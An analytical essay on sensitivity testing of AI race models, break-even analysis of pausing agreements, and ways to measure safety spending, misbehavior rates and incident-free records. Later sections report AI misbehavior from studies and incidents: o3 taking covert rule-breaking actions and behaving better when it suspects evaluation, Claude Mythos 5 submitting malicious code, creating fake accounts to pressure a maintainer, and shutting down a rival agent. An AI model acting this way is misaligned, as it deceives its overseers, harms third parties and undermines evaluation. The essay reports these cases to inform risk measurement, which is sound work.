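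The month costs 2.75 percent in all and returns V/3, so the lab accepts it only if V is above 8.25 percent. For N labs with a monthly discount rate r, the same comparison is V/N against r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize share, the part of the industry's total value that depends on winning (3 out of 6 in the example, or 0.5). A racing lab stops slowing down where the two sides are equal:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

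Gan calls the right-hand side the lab's hurdle. It is about 8.3 percent, the sum of 0.75 percent from discounting and 7.5 percent from the contest.

If a common rule sets one research share for every lab, an extra month delays all of them equally, so nobody's odds change, and the industry counts the whole fall in hazard instead of a third of it. Another month is then worthwhile as long as V is above r, which is 0.25 percent. When labs race, the hurdle is 33 times as high. Under the common rule that is best for the labs, they spend 0.06 percent of their compute on research instead of 50 percent, take 69 months instead of 18, and run a 6 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent.

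### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input, keep the others fixed and solve the model again. The next table shows the results for racing risk, the probability of catastrophe when labs race, which is 75 percent before any input changes. The swing is the gap between the highest and lowest risk in a row, including the starting value. Gan does not report the values in the rows for danger at full speed and the discount rate, but they follow approximately from the same equations.

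| Input and starting value | Lower value | Racing risk | Higher value | Racing risk | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety yield, 0.086 a month | Three quarters | 89% | Double | 44% | 45 points |
| Danger at full speed, 75% | 25% | 30% | 90% | 71% | 45 points |
| Contest sensitivity κ, 0.075 a month | Half | 49% | Double | 81% | 32 points |
| Prize share π, 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 0.75 | 81% | 32 points |
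| Number of labs N, 3 | 2 | 53% | 4 | 81% | 28 points |
| Discount rate r, 0.25% a month | Half | 73% | Double | 80% | 7 points |

Ranked by swing alone, the safety yield and the danger at full speed come first. The two contest parameters come next, then the number of labs, with the discount rate far behind.

The rows for κ and π match because halving either one lowers the hurdle to 4.5 percent, and labs respond only to the hurdle. The two rows are therefore a single test. The number of labs also acts through the hurdle, which is 5.0 percent with two labs and 10.6 percent with four. Three of the rows are capped at 81 percent, the risk when labs spend everything except the 5 percent for safety on capability research. In those rows, the downward movements are a better guide to how much the input matters than the upward ones.

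Safety yield affects the risk both directly and through how labs respond to it. If labs kept spending half of their compute on research, doubling the yield would cut the risk from 75 to 32 percent. Because of risk compensation, however, they raise that share to 95 percent, so the risk falls only to 44 percent and more than a quarter of the reduction is lost.

Raising the danger at full speed from its starting value to 90 percent slightly lowers the risk from racing, because labs respond by slowing down. Full speed here means spending half of compute on research, which racing labs can exceed. At 90 percent danger, a month of delay removes so much hazard that labs spend only about 11 percent of compute on research. If the danger is 25 percent, a month of delay removes so little that they spend the maximum of 95 percent, and the risk ends up at about 30 percent. This result depends on labs knowing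 the danger and responding to it rationally.

The size of each swing also depends on how far the analyst moves the input. In the table, κ varies across a fourfold range and the safety yield across less than threefold. If each instead varies by a quarter in either direction, racing risk runs from 66 to 89 percent for the yield and from about 63 to 81 percent for κ. The yield still has the larger swing, but the difference is smaller than in the table. A fair comparison would use each input's plausible range, which requires some evidence about the input.

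The parameters' order of importance can also change with the question. κ and π are among the parameters that matter most for forecasting a race, but someone designing a common rule can ignore them, because the rule ends the contest and neither then affects the risk. Even raising the safety yield from 0.75 to 2 times its starting value lowers the risk under a common rule only from 7 percent to about 4 percent.

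### Where these tests mislead

Gan also tries a takeoff period that lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18. With κ held at 0.075, racing risk falls from 75 percent to 66 percent. In another version, Gan changes κ so that labs again choose 50 percent research, and racing risk stays at 75 percent. It could not have changed, because Gan fixes the research share and the danger at that share in advance, so this version isn't evidence that the length of the takeoff doesn't matter.

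Refitting hides the effect of the prize share in the same way. If κ doubles whenever π halves, racing risk stays at 75 percent whatever the prize share. A refitted model can still show how an input affects results that the target does not fix. For example, the longer takeoff lowers risk under a common rule from 6 to 4 percent whether or not Gan refits κ.

An analyst who wants to know how racing risk responds to an input should hold κ fixed rather than refit it, because the 50 percent is an assumption about the future. Refitting would be right if the 50 percent were a measurement of how labs behave during takeoff, since any inputs that contradicted it would then be wrong.

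A real measurement of the research share would leave a different problem. Observations identify a parameter when only one value of it is consistent with them. Rearranging the condition for a racing lab gives

κπ = (V − Nr)/(N − 1) = (8.25 − 0.75)/2 = 3.75 percent a month.

The research share therefore identifies only the product of κ and π. A κ of 0.075 with a prize share of 0.5 fits perfectly, but so does 0.05 with 0.75, or 0.15 with 0.25. More precise data on research shares would not help to choose among them. But a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by 1.8 at the lowest κ, 2.5 at the middle one and 6 at the highest, so evidence about how much arriving early has helped companies win would distinguish them.

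This ambiguity doesn't affect the estimate of racing risk, which depends only on the product. It matters if a government can restrain one lab but not the others. Gan finds that, near the starting point, the restrained lab's rivals respond by slowing down if the prize share is above 0.5 and speeding up if it is below. The same observed behavior is consistent with either reaction. Gan's starting value is exactly 0.5, where rivals don't respond to a small restraint but do respond to a large one. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. This is only 27 percent of the reduction that the same rule achieves when it binds every lab.

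Errors elsewhere in the model also distort the fitted product. If labs race partly for national prestige, which the model leaves out, a modeler who fits κ to their behavior will mistake the effect of prestige for a more sensitive contest.

Some inputs leave the equation without a usable solution. When the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose to spend 50 percent of compute on research. In an 18-month takeoff with that share, a month of delay lowers risk by 10.8 percent through added safety knowledge and raises it by 2.6 percent through longer exposure. In a 9-month takeoff, the same danger is concentrated in half the time, so exposure raises risk by 6.4 percent. The value of a month is then highest at 16 percent research and falls beyond that. If κ satisfies the equation at 50 percent, that share is the lab's worst choice, and the lab would do better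 by slowing almost to zero or by racing at full speed.

The equation also fails if the danger at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. At 10 percent, with half of compute on research, a month of delay removes 0.63 percent, which is less than the 0.75 percent that labs require because of discounting alone. Labs would stay at that share only if the contest rewarded lateness. The equation fails as well if the probability of catastrophe under the safety-case regime is above about 49 percent. Gan sets this probability at 40 percent to fit the safety yield, but 50 percent would have been about as easy to defend.

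An analyst needs to report failures like these instead of dropping them, because labs can still race in a short takeoff. With κ held at 0.075, labs in a 9-month takeoff race at the 95 percent limit and run a 77 percent risk. The failing values are also plausible, since Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project whose medians for this period range from 9 to 18 months. A program that tried random inputs and silently discarded those without a solution would therefore leave out short takeoffs, which many people consider likely.

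### Inputs that act together

Racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for a prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard it adds. Gan removes each cause separately and then both together.

| | Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | Each lab counts a third |
|---|---|---|
| No contest | 6% | 12% |
| Contest | 33% | 75% |

When the risk starts at 75 percent, removing the contest cuts it by 63 points and making labs count all of their hazard cuts it by 42. These cuts sum to 105 points, but making both changes together cuts the risk by only 69. When the risk starts at 6 percent, summing the separate effects gives too small a total. The contest alone adds 27 points and the uncounted hazard alone adds 6, but together they add 69. A lab that counts all of its hazard stops at a hurdle of 2.75 percent. Counting only a third of the hazard triples that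 hurdle, including the part that comes from the contest.

Such an interaction can change a conclusion. Gan calculates how much of the extra risk from racing is due to the contest. The share is 91 percent if the contest is counted first and 39 percent if it is counted second, for an average of 65 percent. When Gan refits the model to a danger of 25 percent at full speed, the average falls to 44 percent, so the contest is no longer the larger cause.

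One-at-a-time tests can also get the order of importance wrong. Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, use a model with the output

Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄,

where each input can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. They start with every input at 0.1 and raise each by a tenth. X₄ moves the output by 8.3 percent and X₁ by only 1.75 percent, so X₄ appears to be almost five times as important. But the square of X₁ is nearly flat around 0.1 and steep near 1. Across the whole range, X₁ accounts for 40 percent of the variance in the output and X₄ for 38 percent. The product X₂X₃ can mislead even more. If both inputs start at zero, changing either one alone has no effect at all.

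The problem gets worse as models gain inputs. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) picture all combinations of three inputs as a cube. Someone who starts at the center and changes one input at a time stays inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs, its equivalent covers only a quarter of a percent of the combinations. About a third of the 280 highly cited papers they reviewed relied on one-at-a-time tests. Missing the other combinations matters only when the inputs interact, as the table above shows they do in Gan's model.

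Global methods vary the inputs over their whole ranges. The cheaper of the two common ones is Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris introduced in 1991 in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. It still changes one input at a time, but from many different places:

1. Pick a random value for every input and run the model.
2. Change one input by a set step, run the model again and divide the change in the output by the step.
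3. From this new point, change another input, and continue until every input has changed once.
4. Repeat from other random starting points.

Each input now has a list of effects. Their average size, ignoring signs, shows how much the input matters. Their spread shows whether the effect depends on the input values the model started from. In Qian and Mahdi's example, X₁ and X₄ have almost the same average, 1.04 and 1.00, but the spread is 0.58 for X₁ and zero for X₄. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) uses these numbers to sort inputs into three groups: those with negligible effects, those with large and steady effects, and those whose effects are curved or depend on other inputs. Morris screening can't distinguish curvature from dependence on other inputs, because a large spread can come from either.

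Sobol indices can. They divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their interactions. The first-order index of an input is the share of variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned its exact value:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

where E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output at a given value of Xᵢ.

The small table from Gan's model is enough to calculate a first-order index by hand. Suppose an analyst considers all four cells equally likely. The average risk is then 31.5 percent, and the variance is 731 squared percentage points. The average risk is 9 percent without a contest (the average of 6 and 12) and 54 percent with one (the average of 33 and 75). The variance of those two averages is 506, so the contest has a first-order index of 506/731, or 69 percent. Grouping the cells by whether labs count all their hazard gives averages of 19.5 and 43.5 percent, and an index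 of 20 percent. The remaining 11 percent comes from the interaction between the two inputs. An input's total index includes every interaction it takes part in, so the total is 80 percent for the contest and 31 percent for whether labs count all their hazard. An analyst can leave an input at any fixed value if its total index is close to zero. A low first-order index is not enough, since the input may matter a great deal in combination with another.

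The extra detail takes more computing. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) states that Morris screening requires R(d + 1) runs for d inputs and R starting points, or 220 runs for ten inputs and 20 starts. For Sobol indices, *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) gives N(P + 2) runs for P inputs and N samples, or 12,000 runs for ten inputs and 1,000 samples. Gan's model is small enough to run in a web browser, so either method is practical, but screening makes more sense for large simulations.

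*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies Sobol indices to the related question of whether AI progress could speed itself up indefinitely with no growth in computing power or human researchers. This happens in 49 percent of 200,000 random combinations of the model's six uncertain inputs. Learning how quickly the computing needed for a given AI task falls would remove 45 percent of the variance in the outcome. Growth in research staff has an index of 11 percent, and every other input has an index of 2 percent or less.

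The six indices add up to 61 percent, which leaves 39 percent for interactions. In the model, efficiency and the range of tasks AI can do must both improve fast enough at the same time, so learning that one does reduces the uncertainty only a little without learning the same about the other. The index for growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is zero to two decimal places. That input affects only the range of tasks, which already improves fast enough in 85 percent of the combinations.

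These figures depend on the ranges that Tadepalli chose. Efficiency progress ranks first partly because published estimates of it differ widely, and a narrower range would lower its index. Calculating comparable indices for racing risk would first require ranges for Gan's inputs.

### Finding the value at which a decision flips

Break-even analysis finds the value at which an uncertain input would make another option better than the current choice. An analyst then has to judge only whether the true value is above or below that point, which is often easier than estimating the input.

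In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would pause the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Two states each choose to race or pause. There is no catastrophe if the winner paused. If the winner raced, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.85, a number based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states. In their most hostile case, losing safely is worth 0.

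Racing also gives a state a performance advantage of 0.15 points. The chance of winning follows the same formula as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, and the example below uses a decisiveness of 10. (Roussel and colleagues use the inverse, 0.1, and call it technological uncertainty.) If a state races while an equally capable rival pauses, racing multiplies its odds of winning by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so it wins with probability 0.82.

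If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses wins half the time, so pausing is worth 0.5 to it. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the harm from a catastrophe. The two are equal at C = 1.6, and the state prefers to pause if C is higher.

If the rival races, racing as well is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. Pausing is worth 0.18 − 0.12C, because it leaves an 18 percent chance of winning safely and an 82 percent chance that the rival wins and may cause a catastrophe. The break-even value of C is now 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does whatever it expects the other to do, so it is stable for both to pause or for both to race.

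Putting other inputs into Roussel and colleagues' formulas shows how firm those values are.

| Change | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| A racing winner causes catastrophe 5% of the time | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |
| A racing winner causes catastrophe 30% of the time | C above 0.6 | C above 21 |
| Decisiveness halved to 5 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
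| Losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of 0 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

The rows for catastrophe risk show that when racing is more dangerous, states need less fear of catastrophe to pause together but far more to pause alone. This is because the model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the advantage it gives. Raising the chance that racing causes catastrophe from 15 to 30 percent also doubles the advantage, so a state that pauses alone almost certainly loses. If the danger doubles but the advantage stays at 0.15 points, the break-even values fall to 0.3 and 3.1. Anyone using the model for policy should therefore estimate the danger and the safety tax separately.

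Even so, the lower break-even value is useful. At C = 1.6, the gap in value between losing the race and a catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. A government that equates loss of control with human extinction would probably put C well above that, even if it couldn't give an exact number. Unless C is above 8.9, though, its choice depends on its rival's, so it would still need to know whether its rival agreed.

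Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take up the next problem, which is whether an agreement would last once states had signed it. They propose tamper-resistant processors on AI chips that would let states check how others use them. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth U, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state that cheats first starts a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability p. If there is no catastrophe, the cheater wins with probability q. Nobody gains by cheating as long as

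U × (1 − p) × q < 1.

For U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the break-even value of q is 74 percent. Reducing p to 0.05 lowers it only to 70 percent, but raising U to 2 lowers it to 56 percent. In this range, the break-even value depends far more on how much a state wants to win than on how dangerous the race is. Aarne and Petrie point out the sensitivity to U. They also warn that states would probably prefer losing to a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting. If losing is worth 0.3, the break-even value falls to 68 percent.

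If the danger is high enough, cheating would be unprofitable even for a state that was certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U, which would be 67 percent for U = 1.5. But their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U, or 33 percent, so the agreement is easier to sustain than they say.

A break-even chance of winning is more practical when an analyst converts it into the lead a cheater would need. If Gan's contest formula applied to two states, a cheater would need a 14-month lead for a 74 percent chance of winning at a κ of 0.075. The cheater would need 28 months at half that κ and 7 months at double. Inspectors would have to catch a violation before the cheater could build such a lead, so the time they have depends on κ, which Gan fitted to an assumed research share.

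## Measuring safety effort and what it achieves

The safety yield is among the inputs that most affect Gan's results, but Gan had to fit it to an illustration. Measuring it would require data on how much safety work developers do and how much that work reduces the danger. The best figures on the amount of safety work cover one company for one week. Researchers have only proxies for the reduction in danger, mainly how often models misbehave in tests.

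### How much safety work developers do

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its compute use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20 went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The share was 12 percent for research led by AI agents. Safety work here includes alignment research, evaluations, and interpretability, which is the study of how models work internally.

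The 6 percent is a share of research compute, whereas Gan's scenario gives safety 5 percent of all compute. Gan reports, from the registration statement Anthropic filed before its stock-market listing, that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If the other 73 percent had all gone to research, safety would have received 4.4 percent of the total. But that 73 percent also includes free users and other internal use. If research took half of all spending, safety's share would have been 3 percent. In Gan's model, these shares would lower the learning multiplier from 1 to between 0.89 and 0.97, so the assumed 5 percent is slightly high.

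Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At 3 to 4.4 percent, safety research would have used roughly $170 million to $240 million of that. This is a crude estimate because it applies the share from one July week to the three months before it. One week is also a short sample because compute use varies so much. If a large training run doubles research compute for a few weeks, a 6 percent safety share falls to 3 percent even though the amount of safety work hasn't changed. Gan adds that Anthropic sorted the compute using best-effort labels and plans its capacity as one pool, so an outsider would struggle to check the result.

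Figures for total spending are easier to find than figures for safety spending. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts Anthropic's expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but it can't separate the cost of staff. Epoch AI also cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That total is little help unless we know what share goes to safety, since 1 percent would be $500 million and 6 percent would be $3 billion.

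Companies' promises about safety resources are a poor substitute for records of what they actually used. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models and hire independent auditors, sets no minimum for safety compute.

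Compute may also be a poor measure of safety effort. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs, so a company could employ many safety researchers and still report spending a small share of its compute on safety. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related work such as policy. These totals rely on rough estimates for many organizations, and developers don't regularly publish how many of their staff work on safety.

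Publications offer an indirect measure of safety effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of companies' research posts and papers into safety, capabilities and other topics, then estimates how the safety share changes over time. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI or Anthropic, because DeepMind lists papers in an index, and adding a paper there takes less effort than featuring a post on a company's website. A company that stops publishing capabilities research for commercial reasons will also appear to care more about safety, even if its researchers' work hasn't changed.

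### Telling safety research from capability research

All of these figures depend on what counts as safety work. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as a way to make AI systems follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots far more useful. A developer could honestly report it as either safety work or product improvement.

When work advances safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work. The company therefore calls its 6 percent safety share conservative, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. How conservative it is depends on how much work advances both equally. If such work took another 10 percent of research compute, a developer that counted half of it as safety would report 11 percent instead of 6 for the same work.

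A regulator that required a minimum safety share would have to make these judgments about companies that know their own research much better than it does. With the AI Futures Project's publication requirement, the regulator could avoid most of these judgments. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

The minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability. It would rise to perhaps 25 percent once the rule appeared to produce more safety progress than capability progress. Companies could withhold code that reveals how their models are built, and researchers could ask outside auditors to approve other exceptions.

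The main drawback is that companies might keep their best models and methods out of the published experiments to avoid leaking them. The research would then cover systems unlike the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this tradeoff and describes an alternative in which auditors privately verify the safety work and estimate how much its capability insights are worth to the company. This would be harder to enforce, but it would produce an estimate of how much safety research advances capabilities. Race models need that estimate, and publication alone does not provide it.

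### What safeguards cost

The safety tax is easier to measure than the benefit of safety research, at least for a single safeguard. The best-documented case is a set of filters that Anthropic built to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested the filters on 10,000 synthetic attacks. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

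A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system with much lower overhead. It screens every conversation with a filter that uses little compute, and runs a more compute-intensive filter only on suspicious cases. It adds about 1 percent to compute and refuses 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

To use these numbers in a race model, an analyst has to convert them into research speed. Suppose a lab has Gan's starting shares, with 45 percent of compute serving customers and 50 percent in capability research, and takes the extra compute for its filters from research. The 2025 filters would use 10.7 percentage points of the lab's compute. Research would slow by 11 percent, since its pace grows with the square root of compute. The 2026 filters would slow it by less than half a percent. A modeler who fixed the safety tax at its 2025 value would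 therefore overstate it more than twentyfold within a year.

These filters guard against misuse by people, but most race models are about loss of control. Safeguards against loss of control include monitors that screen each action a developer's own AI agents propose before they carry it out. Anthropic tracks how much delay its monitors add, which is a direct measure of how much such safeguards slow research.

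Holding back a product is more expensive, and the cost is harder to estimate. When Anthropic finished Claude Mythos in 2026, it first gave the model only to cybersecurity firms, because the model could find exploitable flaws in nearly all important software. An analyst can count the months of delay but doesn't know what the company would have earned from an immediate release, or whether a shortage of compute would have delayed the release anyway.

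### What misbehavior rates can show

A misbehavior rate is the share of a model's actions or test runs in which it does something its developers did not intend, such as deceiving them or getting around a restriction. Its link to danger is easiest to see by splitting the hazard into three factors:

λ = N·m·c.

Here N is the number of decisions that AI models make each month, m is the misbehavior rate, and c is the probability that one act of misbehavior leads to catastrophe. If safety work halves m and doesn't change N or c, it halves the hazard. But N and c also change across model generations. If a new generation misbehaves a tenth as often but makes four times as many decisions, and each act of misbehavior is five times as likely to lead to catastrophe, the hazard doubles.

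Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A block can be a false alarm, and monitors can miss real misbehavior, so a lower rate next year could mean either better models or monitors that miss more. Failures can also do more harm even as they become rarer. *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's report on the model of that name, describes the model as making the usual mistakes less often than any earlier one. But people give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely, so its failures could be the most dangerous yet.

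Comparing versions of the same model removes some of these complications. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. The share of tests in which it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, a 32-fold reduction. If the same reduction applied to all later hazard, it would equal the effect of 40 months of research at Gan's fitted safety yield.

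That conversion is not yet justified, because models can recognize tests. Schoen and colleagues found that o3's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being evaluated. The model took fewer covert actions when they altered its reasoning to make it more aware of being evaluated, and more when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside of testing.

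The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had the same difficulty when it compared generations of Claude models. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test with internet access on and safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that in the institute's replays of the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

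Suppose, for illustration, that a model attacks in 30 percent of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 10 percent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20 percent of runs, its overall attack rate is 26 percent. A successor with the same tendencies that suspects a test in 70 percent of runs attacks in only 16 percent. Counting only runs in which the model does not mention a test would help, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The institute also told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, and this did not lower the attack rate. The model may not have believed it, or may have attacked regardless.

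A low rate of harm can also result from a model's limited capabilities. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that judgment in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

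A modeler may therefore learn almost nothing about the safety yield from a safe year, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe would be safe with or without safety research. The argument also has to be made again for every stronger model, with good evidence about its capabilities. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR concluded that Anthropic's staff survey on how close AI was to automating research provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted missing answers as "no".

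*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by Anthropic's models as very low, though not negligible. According to the Japanese technology news site ITmedia (2026), the company's August 2026 report raised the rating to low. This would be consistent with capabilities growing faster than safety, but neither rating comes with a number, so a modeler can't tell whether the risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

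A rating can also rise without the models becoming more dangerous, because the assessors notice something they had missed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic decided in August that the risk its models had posed in February 2026 was low rather than very low, after realizing that it had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback.

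Even a correct estimate for today's models may not apply to the next ones. Suppose three successive generations misbehave in 4, 2 and 1 percent of tests. If the rate kept halving, the fourth would misbehave in 0.5 percent, but that generation may be the first able to tell when it is being monitored. New settings can also reveal new behavior. When Anthropic put several copies of Claude in a shared workspace and had them compete for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Tests of one agent working alone could not have measured how often that happens.

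### What a record without catastrophes can show

If misbehavior rates are hard to interpret, an analyst might prefer to look at catastrophes directly. None has happened, and statistics can turn that into an upper limit on the hazard. With a constant hazard λ, the probability of getting through T months without a catastrophe is e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper limit is the hazard at which such a quiet record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

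e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0/T.

After 36 months, the limit is 3.0/36, or about 8 percent a month. The table lists the limit for other periods and the probability of catastrophe in the following year if the hazard were at that limit.

| Months without a catastrophe | Highest monthly hazard not ruled out | Probability of catastrophe over the next 12 months at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 95% |
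| 36 | 8.3% | 63% |
| 60 | 5.0% | 45% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 11% |

Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be compatible with a better-than-even chance of one in the fourth. Showing that the hazard is below 1 percent a month would take 300 months, or 25 years, but Gan's entire takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed.

Pooling data from several companies doesn't solve this. Five developers would accumulate 300 developer-months in five years, which would put the upper limit on each one's hazard at 1 percent a month if all five were equally dangerous. But the industry's hazard is the sum of the five, so its upper limit is still 5 percent a month.

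An analyst can get a narrower answer by combining the record with a prior belief. Suppose the prior is an exponential distribution for the hazard, which gives low values more weight than high ones, with an average of 5 percent a month. After 36 quiet months, the average falls to 1.8 percent. With a prior average of 1 percent, it falls to 0.7 percent. The second estimate is less than half the first solely because the priors differ.

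The assumption of a constant hazard is the weakest part, because the hazard could rise steeply near the end of takeoff, as it does in Gan's scenario. No number of incident-free months with weaker models can rule that out.

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they can supply more data. Suppose inspectors record four serious near misses in 36 months, and one near miss in a hundred would have become a catastrophe. The estimated hazard is 4/36 × 0.01, or 0.11 percent a month, with a 95 percent range from 0.03 to 0.28 percent. The top of that range is far below the limit of 8 percent, but only because the example assumes the ratio of one in a hundred. If the ratio could be anywhere from one in ten to one in a thousand, the central estimate alone ranges from 1.1 percent to 0.011 percent.

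Near-miss data have corrected a badly wrong estimate before. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study calculated that a nuclear reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, reviewed incident reports from American plants for 1969 to 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. They estimated that severe core damage occurred 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years, or 34 to 90 times the rate calculated in the 1975 study.

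### How other fields estimated the effect of safety spending

Economists of computer security have had a formula for the safety function since Gordon and Loeb published *The Economics of Information Security Investment* in 2002. A system has a probability v of a breach without extra spending, and a firm can lower it by investing an amount z. Gordon and Loeb proposed two breach functions:

S₁ = v/(αz + 1)^β and S₂ = v^(αz + 1),

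where α and β describe how productive the spending is.

Suppose spending $1 million lowers the probability of a breach from 60 to 30 percent. With β = 1, the first function fits at α = 1 per million dollars, and the second fits at α = 1.36. If the firm spends $3 million, the first predicts a 15 percent chance of a breach and the second predicts 7.5 percent. The difference is larger for a system that starts with a 95 percent chance. Spending $1 million still halves that chance to 48 percent under the first function, but lowers it only to 89 percent under the second. Someone using the second function might leave the most vulnerable systems unprotected because protecting them costs too much. The same choice between functions arises in AI, since safety work may help much less when the danger is very high.

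Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both functions, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it expects from a breach. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed another function that satisfies their assumptions but justifies spending up to 50 percent. The 37 percent limit, which firms quote as a general rule of thumb, therefore depends on the shape of the curve.

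Data have done little to settle the shape. Tanaka, Matsuura and Sudoh (2005), in *Vulnerability and information security investment*, tested whether spending by Japanese local governments varied with vulnerability as the model predicts. They did not estimate how many breaches the spending prevented. That is hard to estimate because organizations that expect more attacks also spend more, so a simple comparison can make security spending look useless or even harmful.

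Researchers have had more success measuring the effects of single safeguards. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023) found that requiring a second proof of identity on Microsoft accounts reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent, and by 98.6 percent for accounts whose passwords had leaked. The researchers could measure this because attackers compromise accounts constantly. Account holders who choose extra protection may also be more careful in other ways, so these figures may slightly overstate the safeguard's effect.

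Nuclear regulators have no such supply of accidents, so they break an accident into steps that happen often enough to count. One example is a station blackout, the loss of all electric power at a plant. A reactor needs power to cool its core even after it shuts down. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators should start, and a blackout follows only if they fail too. Engineers can measure how often the grid fails and how often generators don't start, then multiply the rates along the chain to estimate how often a blackout would damage the core.

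In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to be able to withstand a blackout for a set time. Its staff estimated that the rule would lower the frequency of core damage caused by blackouts from 4.2 to 1.6 per 100,000 reactor-years, at an average cost of about $600,000 per reactor. In a 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule*, the staff put the actual reduction at 3.2 instead of the expected 2.6. With about 100 US reactors, the expected reduction would prevent one accident every 385 years, which is too few to detect by counting accidents.

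This is close to what race modelers need, which is a known cost paired with a known change in danger. In a similar chain for AI, a model might attempt something harmful, a monitor might miss it, and staff might fail to stop it in time. Developers could measure each step separately by planting harmful actions and counting how many get through.

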